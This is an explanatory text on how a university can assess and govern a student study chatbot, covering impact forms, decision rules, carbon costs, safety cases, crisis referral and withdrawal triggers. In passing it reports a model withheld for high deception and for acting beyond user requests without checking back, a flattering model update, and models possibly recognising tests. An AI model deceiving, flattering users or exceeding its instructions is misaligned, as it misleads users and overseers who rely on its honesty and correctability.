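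### What the form misses

The form works less well for the study assistant as planned. The wellbeing question has four possible answers, scored from one point for little or no impact to four for very high impact. If the university changed its answer from moderate to very high, the total would rise from 61 to 63 and the chatbot would stay at Level II. If it also gave the top answer on the ecosystem question, the total would reach only 66, or 39%. The score would therefore still be in the "moderate" band even if a committee concluded that the chatbot was likely to do permanent damage to students' health and to an ecosystem.

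This happens because the form adds everything together, so a low score in one area dilutes a high one in another. The designers chose a total because it is quick to calculate, makes hundreds of different projects comparable, and discourages officials from arguing their way out of each answer. But a deployer that wants each risk to be acceptable on its own has to look at the individual answers as well as the level.

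The form also focuses on decisions, such as refusing someone a benefit. Like the incident databases, it has no obvious place to record a student's gradually increasing reliance on a chatbot. "Human involvement in the final decision" has no obvious meaning when the tool only generates conversation, and the questions on reversibility make most sense for single events.

The ecosystem question is similarly limited because it covers only the effects of the decision. It suits software that helps to approve a mine or set a fishing quota. Processing 24 million prompts uses electricity and water whatever the decision, but the form has no field for kilowatt-hours, litres or the data centre's location. The university would have to attach its own estimate.

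One advantage of the form over many safety tests is that it includes questions about why the department wants to automate and what would happen if it didn't. A university that answered these honestly might find that it was buying the chatbot mainly because other universities had one.

### Whether assessments change decisions

Direct evidence on AI impact assessments is scarce, so older forms of assessment are the best guide. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan (2008) compared two American departments that planned to put radio chips in travel documents. The same law required both to assess the effects on privacy. The State Department did little with the requirement when it designed its electronic passport, while the Department of Homeland Security treated privacy more seriously. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute much of the difference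 to Homeland Security's privacy office, which had expert staff, some independence and outside scrutiny. These cases show that the same legal duty can produce very different results, though two cases can't establish a general rule.

Environmental impact assessment has a longer record. In *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, Cashmore and colleagues (2004) reviewed the research and concluded that these assessments had only a limited role in decisions about whether to approve projects and how to design them, mainly because the assessments were loosely connected to the decisions. Some effects are hard to count, however, because they happen before a plan is submitted. For example, a developer who expects an assessment may drop the worst site early, which a study of submitted plans would not detect.

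Organisations may also avoid the paperwork altogether. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the other 373 broke the law, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether it covers their software. California's exemption for educational settings and New York's for research assistants could let chatbot deployers exempt themselves in a similar way.

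These studies suggest that the university should care more about when it completes the form and who can act on the answers than about which form it uses. If the project team completes the form after the university has signed a three-year contract, even a Level IV result may change little more than the wording of the notice to students.

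## Deciding whether to deploy, change or withdraw the tool

The university now has test scores, survey results and an estimate of its chatbot's electricity use, but it still has to decide how much risk to accept. Fearnley and Habli point out that no universal standard for this exists. Safety engineers use criteria that vary by industry and application, and they rely on existing good practice, but student chatbots are too new to have much of it. The university therefore has to choose a rule for deciding, and different rules can give different answers.

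### Four decision rules

The strictest rule is to set fixed limits that the tool must meet whatever its benefits. For example, the university might refuse to launch unless a trained person is always available to a suicidal student. Fixed limits suit harms that are hard to compare, because nobody has to weigh water use against students' loneliness. They also give the best protection to people who gain nothing from the tool, such as a flatmate who receives abusive messages, because helping 24,000 other people with statistics can't offset that harm.

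Fixed limits work less well when the evidence is uncertain. If the limit were one dangerous reply in every 1,000 conversations with suicidal students, the university would need about 3,000 test conversations with no dangerous replies to be reasonably sure of meeting it. Otherwise, it would have to decide in advance whether inconclusive results count as a pass or a fail. A limit of zero would be worse, because no service for 24,000 people, including the counselling service, could guarantee it. Limits work best on things the university controls, such as whether someone answers the phone.

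British safety engineers often follow a different rule. They reduce each risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains, which they call keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Suppose a safeguard costs $40,000 a year and would prevent harm that the university values at $15,000. The university wouldn't buy it if it weighed costs and benefits equally. Under ALARP, if the university takes "grossly" to mean more than three times, it should spend up to $45,000, so it would buy the safeguard.

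Under ALARP the university considers each hazard separately, so a good result on water can't offset a bad one on loneliness. The university still has to weigh each harm against money, at least roughly. The bias towards safety helps when the size of a harm is uncertain, but it can also lead to heavy spending on a safeguard that may not work. Harm to non-users counts in full. The main weakness is that ALARP doesn't require the university to justify the activity itself. The university could make a pointless chatbot as safe as practicable without considering whether the flatmate, or a town near the data centre, should bear any risk from it. For this reason, engineers usually combine ALARP with an upper limit on the risk they will accept.

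In a cost-benefit analysis, the university would express every benefit and harm in money and go ahead if the total was positive. This allows different kinds of harm to be compared, if someone can put a price on each. Analysts account for uncertainty by multiplying the size of a harm by its probability, which is reasonable for frequent small losses but unreliable for rare disasters. Suppose the university values preventing a death at $10 million. If the chatbot has a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to a death each year, the expected annual loss is $10,000. If the chance is one in 20, it is $500,000. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, and the difference could determine whether the university goes ahead.

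Adding everything up also ignores who gains and who loses. If 24,000 students each save time worth $10, the $240,000 gain outweighs $100,000 of harm to a few people who never used the chatbot. The university's total is positive even if nobody compensates those people, though economists often reply that the winners could do so and still come out ahead.

The university could instead score each option on several criteria and compare the scores side by side. Anthropic's five dimensions of harm are a partial example, because the company considers them separately and publishes no weights for combining them. The university could show uncertain scores as ranges and put non-users in a separate row.

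Picking a single winner is difficult because the result can depend on how the scores are weighted. Suppose a full release scores 9 out of 10 for study help and 3 for protecting students in crisis, while a restricted release scores 6 and 7. With equal weights, the restricted release wins by 6.5 to 6.0. If study help counts for 60% of the total, the full release wins by 6.6 to 6.4. A committee that had already made up its mind could probably find weights to support its choice, and could give the non-users' row almost no weight.

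The university does better to combine these rules. It can use a few fixed limits to eliminate options, compare the remaining ones without adding up their scores, and use ALARP to improve the option it prefers. Money is a sensible measure for things the university pays for, such as electricity and staff time, and a rough estimate in money can show whether a harm is large or small.

### Putting a price on the carbon

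The social cost of carbon is the estimated dollar value of the damage from releasing one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Published estimates differ a good deal, partly because economists disagree about how much weight to give damage many decades away. If the university's government uses $200 a tonne, the chatbot's 9 tonnes a year would cost $1,800, or 7.5 cents for each weekly user. If 60% of the use would have happened on similar chatbots anyway, deploying the chatbot adds only 3.6 tonnes, or $720. Even at $1,000 a tonne, the full 9 tonnes would cost $9,000, far less than a counsellor's salary.

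No reasonable carbon price would therefore change the decision about a mostly text-based assistant. But the calculation leaves out water, mining waste and every other kind of environmental damage, so its result is the same whether the data centre is in a wet region or a dry one. It also doesn't measure the university's influence as a buyer. The $1,800 won't repair any damage unless the university spends it on something like replacing old laboratory freezers.

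Local water use is easier to handle with a fixed limit. The university can refuse to run its chatbot from a site where residents are short of water, however low the carbon emissions are.

### Making a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The method is established in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but AI developers are still working towards it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain kinds of training on the most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and expects the rigour of those older industries to be hard to match, because AI models gain unexpected abilities as they improve.

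The university can copy the structure of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), but it needs its own claims about wellbeing and the environment. The report's section on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, makes eight main claims, one of which is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The section then lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and gives an overall judgement. The full report is 186 pages long and covers three catastrophic risks: misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*.

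Its overall claim might be that, with companion features off and staff on call, the chatbot is acceptably safe for helping students aged 18 or over with coursework until the next review. Companion features here mean a personality that claims to have feelings, a memory for personal matters, and unprompted messages asking how the student is. The table outlines the supporting claims.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
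|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot seldom helps with abuse | Several layers of protection would have to fail together | 3,000 harmful requests without a success; few refusals of harmless ones | A way round the filters that other students could easily copy |
| A suicidal student can reach a person | The chatbot gives the right number, and someone always answers | Counsellors' grades on 50 local scenarios; test calls at night and at weekends | An unanswered test call, or a reply that offers no route to a person |
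| Students do not become much lonelier | The chatbot has no companion features and suggests working with others | A randomised pilot lasting one term | Students with access end the term clearly lonelier than those without |
| The environmental cost is small and strains no local supply | Most use is text, within an annual budget | The supplier's energy figures and data-centre locations | Use above 25 MWh a year, or a move to a site short of water |
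| The list of harms is complete enough | People with different concerns have reviewed it | Written comments from students, counsellors and lecturers | A serious complaint about a harm nobody listed |

The argument column needs as much scrutiny as the evidence. Suppose a model and a filter each miss 10% of abusive requests. Only 1% get past both if their failures are unrelated, but 10% do if they miss the same requests. A filter built on the same model as the chatbot may well miss the same requests, so the university should test the two together.

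The claim about loneliness has the weakest support in the table because the evidence for it doesn't exist before launch. The university can't justify that claim for 24,000 weekly users. It can make a more modest case for a pilot, which would expose fewer students and produce the missing evidence.

The last column makes it possible to prove the university wrong. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. She is writing about humans losing control of AI, where the science is much less developed than in crisis counselling, but a university can be just as vague. A promise to "take wellbeing seriously", for instance, is much harder to check than a claim that someone will answer the phone at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

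Someone also has to check that the safeguards are running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A university could have a similar gap on a smaller scale if its phone app or a lecturer's test page bypassed the distress filter. Sending a test message through every route each week would reveal the gap.

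People who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. Anthropic's report includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, which is an interesting experiment but not really an independent opinion. The university could pay someone chosen by the students' union to write the opposing case, with access to the same test results.

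### Students in crisis who would use another chatbot

At the rates OpenAI published for ChatGPT, about 36 students a week would show the university's chatbot explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the university cancelled the project, those students would still be in crisis, and many would tell a public chatbot instead. The decision therefore depends on how many more or fewer of them would reach someone who could help if the university deployed its chatbot than if it cancelled the project.

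Suppose that without the university's chatbot, 22 of the 36 would have told a public chatbot, and 30% of those 22 would then have reached a person. The other 14 would have told no chatbot, and 40% of them would have reached a friend, a relative or a counsellor. In total, about 12 of the 36 would have reached someone.

If staff support the university's chatbot and half the students reach a person, the total rises to 18. If the chatbot only gives out a phone number and does as well as a public chatbot, 30% reach a person and the total is about 11. On these assumptions, an unstaffed release is slightly worse than no release, because some students would use the chatbot instead of telling a person. The university's chatbot would have to connect at least 34% of these students with a person to be better than no release.

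All these percentages are invented, and good ones would be hard to get. The counselling service could ask new clients who or what they told first, but that would miss the students who never came. Still, the calculation shows why "they would use ChatGPT anyway" is not enough to justify a launch.

Staffed referral is expensive mainly because someone has to be available all the time. If a second check cuts the flags to 53 a week, reading them takes about 13 hours. But covering all 168 hours of the week takes about four and a half full-time posts, before allowing for holidays and sickness. At $70,000 a post, that costs $315,000 a year, or 175 times the price of the carbon.

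ALARP can help the university judge whether that is too much. In the example, staffing connects about seven more students a week with a person than providing only a phone number would, or roughly 290 over the academic year if each week's students are different. This costs about $1,100 per additional student, which is hard to call grossly disproportionate. If students confided in the study assistant only a fifth as often, the cost would be about $5,500 per additional student, and the university would have good reason to share a rota with others or pay an existing crisis service.

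### Comparing the options

The university has four main options.

| Option | What students gain | Main drawback | What the university learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release, including companion features | Study help, and company at any hour | Thousands may come to rely on it before anyone measures the effect | Little about cause, because it has no comparison group |
| Release without companion features and with staffed referral | Study help, and a quick route to a person | High staffing costs; effects on loneliness remain unknown | How often students need referral and whether they get it |
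| Randomised pilot | Study help for half of about 3,900 volunteers | Other students wait; the pilot is too small to detect rare harms | Whether access has a fairly large average effect |
| No release | Whatever else the money buys | Many students go on using public chatbots with no link to campus help | Little, unless it surveys students anyway |

Supporters of a full release reasonably argue that most students are adults, that some have nobody to talk to at two in the morning, and that those who want a companion can easily find one elsewhere, perhaps with weaker safeguards. A chatbot can also relieve loneliness for a while, but the trials do not show that the relief lasts. The university would be offering the features under its own name, and it can add a memory or a personality later more easily than it can remove one from students who have grown attached to it.

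The best argument against releasing the chatbot is that the money could do more good elsewhere. The same $315,000 would pay for four or five extra counsellors, so a fair comparison is between the chatbot and those counsellors. The university should hire the counsellors unless the chatbot's study help is good enough to justify the spending or it reaches distressed students who would never have made an appointment.

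A restricted release without a pilot would help more students sooner, but because everyone who wanted the chatbot would get it, the university would lose the chance to compare similar students with and without it. On the available evidence, a defensible choice is to begin a randomised pilot of the restricted version in September, with staffed referral from the first day. If the safety case holds, the university can open it to all adult students in January.

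The pilot will be too small to show whether the referral system works. If about 1,960 students have access and 60% of them use the chatbot each week, then at ChatGPT's rates fewer than two students a week would show signs of suicidal planning, or about 21 over a 12-week term if no student is counted twice. Staff would therefore also need regular drills with invented cases.

The university should not release the chatbot if it can't find staff for the referral line, if the supplier can't switch off the companion features, or if the pilot shows clear harm. It should also reconsider if its survey finds that few students use public chatbots, because the deployment would then introduce many students to AI conversation for the first time. A good trial showing that companion features reduce loneliness over a whole term, compared with no chatbot, would be a reason to offer them.

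The right answer also depends on the institution. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) contrasts a multinational that has its own lawyers and audit procedures with a small recruitment company that buys a ready-made AI tool and has little capacity to oversee it. A small college with one part-time counsellor could reasonably reject a chatbot that a large university accepts.

### How two developers made the decision

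OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked without checking back for further directions. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

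The case shows that a company can still refuse a release after paying for the training and planning a date. A developer can also stop at several points. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, use by the company's own staff and public release. A university has fewer chances to stop, mainly before it signs the contract and before it launches the service.

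Anthropic's decisions have had more outside scrutiny. In its August 2026 report, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this rating in October for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

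Any deployer needs to know why a tool is safe, because the reason may not last. If a tool is safe only because its model has limited capability, a more capable model can make it unsafe. Similarly, a university might have no serious incident in the chatbot's first term because few students confided in it, and wrongly conclude that its referral system worked.

The October review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it or remove passages, though it removed none. METR had much more access for its next project, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had best informed METR's conclusions. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. A university reading an outside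 review of its supplier should therefore check what the reviewers saw, what they could publish and who had final approval.

Both decisions concerned how models behave, and neither was based on users' wellbeing or on electricity and water use. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 did concern wellbeing, but it came after the update had reached all users. In Dublin, the grid operator paused new connections for data centres because the local grid was short of capacity. The pause applied regardless of what software the data centres would run.

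### Triggers for changing or withdrawing the tool

The university should decide before the launch what would make it change or withdraw the chatbot, because afterwards there will be 24,000 users and a budget to defend. Each trigger has to be clear enough for two people with the same data to agree on whether it has been met, which can be difficult even for experts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

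The table suggests some triggers for the university.

| What happens | What the university does |
|---|---|
| A counsellor confirms that the chatbot encouraged a student to harm herself | Suspends the service that day and tells the supplier |
| Nobody answers a test call to the referral line within ten minutes | Shows an outside crisis line at once; suspends the service if the fault lasts a day |
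| The supplier changes the model | Returns to the old version, or suspends the service until the new one passes the tests |
| The pilot committee finds clear evidence of harm | Ends access for the pilot group and cancels the January release |
| Electricity use reaches 20 MWh before the year ends | Switches off video and agent tasks, and reviews the 25 MWh budget |
| The supplier moves the service to a place short of water | Asks for another site, and leaves when the contract allows if it is refused |

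Some worrying numbers should lead to an investigation rather than a shutdown. If the chatbot records an average of 36 students a week with signs of suicide risk, a count of 49 or more will happen by chance about once in a 40-week year. Two such weeks in a row would be much stronger evidence of a change, since that would happen by chance about once in 50 years. Even then, exams might be the cause, and withdrawing the chatbot in exam week could remove a route to help when students needed it.

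Model changes will probably be the most frequent reason to reconsider the decision. A university that runs an open model on its own machines can choose when to update it, and François and colleagues count this kind of control as a protection against unexpected changes. But the university would also have to supply some of the filters that usually come with a closed model, so the extra control makes sense only if it has the staff to use it.

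People disagree about how binding such triggers should be. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute between Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin criticised the company for abandoning its commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk, regardless of what its competitors did. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

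No list of triggers can anticipate everything, so some flexibility in applying them is useful. But the argument for flexibility is weaker at a university, which can pause a study assistant without falling behind in a technological race. A reasonable compromise is to let the person in charge override a trigger only by giving written reasons that students can read within a week. No one should be able to override the trigger for a reply that encouraged self-harm.

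Withdrawal also needs a plan. Students should be able to download their notes, and the page should keep showing the counselling number after the chatbot is removed. Anyone who has talked to it most evenings may take the loss badly, so counsellors should know the withdrawal date in advance.

### Who decides, and who can object

One named person should be responsible for the decision. The head of student services might be a better choice than the head of IT, who probably bought the tool and will have to explain the wasted money if it fails. That person and a deputy both need the authority to switch the chatbot off on a Saturday night without calling a meeting.

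That person should review the evidence four weeks after the launch, at the end of the first term and then once a year, as well as after any trigger. At the annual review, they should first ask whether the university would buy the tool again, given what it now knows. Otherwise a tool that nobody would choose again can stay in use for years because nobody has a particular reason to withdraw it.

Terren argues that institutions need clear lines of responsibility, ways to challenge decisions, and openness about who benefits and who bears the risk. François and colleagues found that the communities AI harms most have too few ways to take part in decisions about it. The university could let a panel of students, counsellors and lecturers demand a review within ten days. The panel should include a student who avoids the chatbot and someone who has used the counselling service, if either is willing.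 People who live near the data centre can't easily join a campus panel, but the university can publish the centre's location and accept complaints from anyone.

When consulted, the panel may agree to a risk that falls mainly on people outside it who haven't consented, such as a flatmate or a town's residents. This is another reason to keep a few fixed limits that a majority can't vote away.

### Common ways the decision goes wrong

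Managers often want to give a committee one number. Suppose the chatbot scores 95 out of 100 on misuse, accuracy and energy use, but 40 on its replies to suicidal students. The average is 81, which looks good but hides a reason to stop. Canada's official questionnaire has the same weakness. The committee should see the lowest score first, along with any limit the chatbot has failed to meet.

Another common mistake is to assess the tool after buying it. If the university signs a three-year contract for $900,000 and then discovers that the chatbot mishandles crises, it owes the money whether or not it keeps the chatbot. The payment is therefore no reason to continue, but withdrawal will still look like a waste of money. To avoid this, the university can pay for a short trial, run its tests before signing, and insist on a right to end the contract if the supplier changes the model or withholds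 the agreed figures.

Sometimes the assessors can suggest a warning label or an extra filter but have no power to refuse deployment, and somebody senior has already announced the launch. Terren lists the institution's incentives among the risks of a deployment, and a university that hopes to save money on tutors has a strong incentive to want a favourable assessment. Before the assessment begins, the university's head should state in writing that the tool can be refused and name the person who can refuse it. If nobody is willing to sign that statement, the university should decide who has that authority before spending any money on tests.
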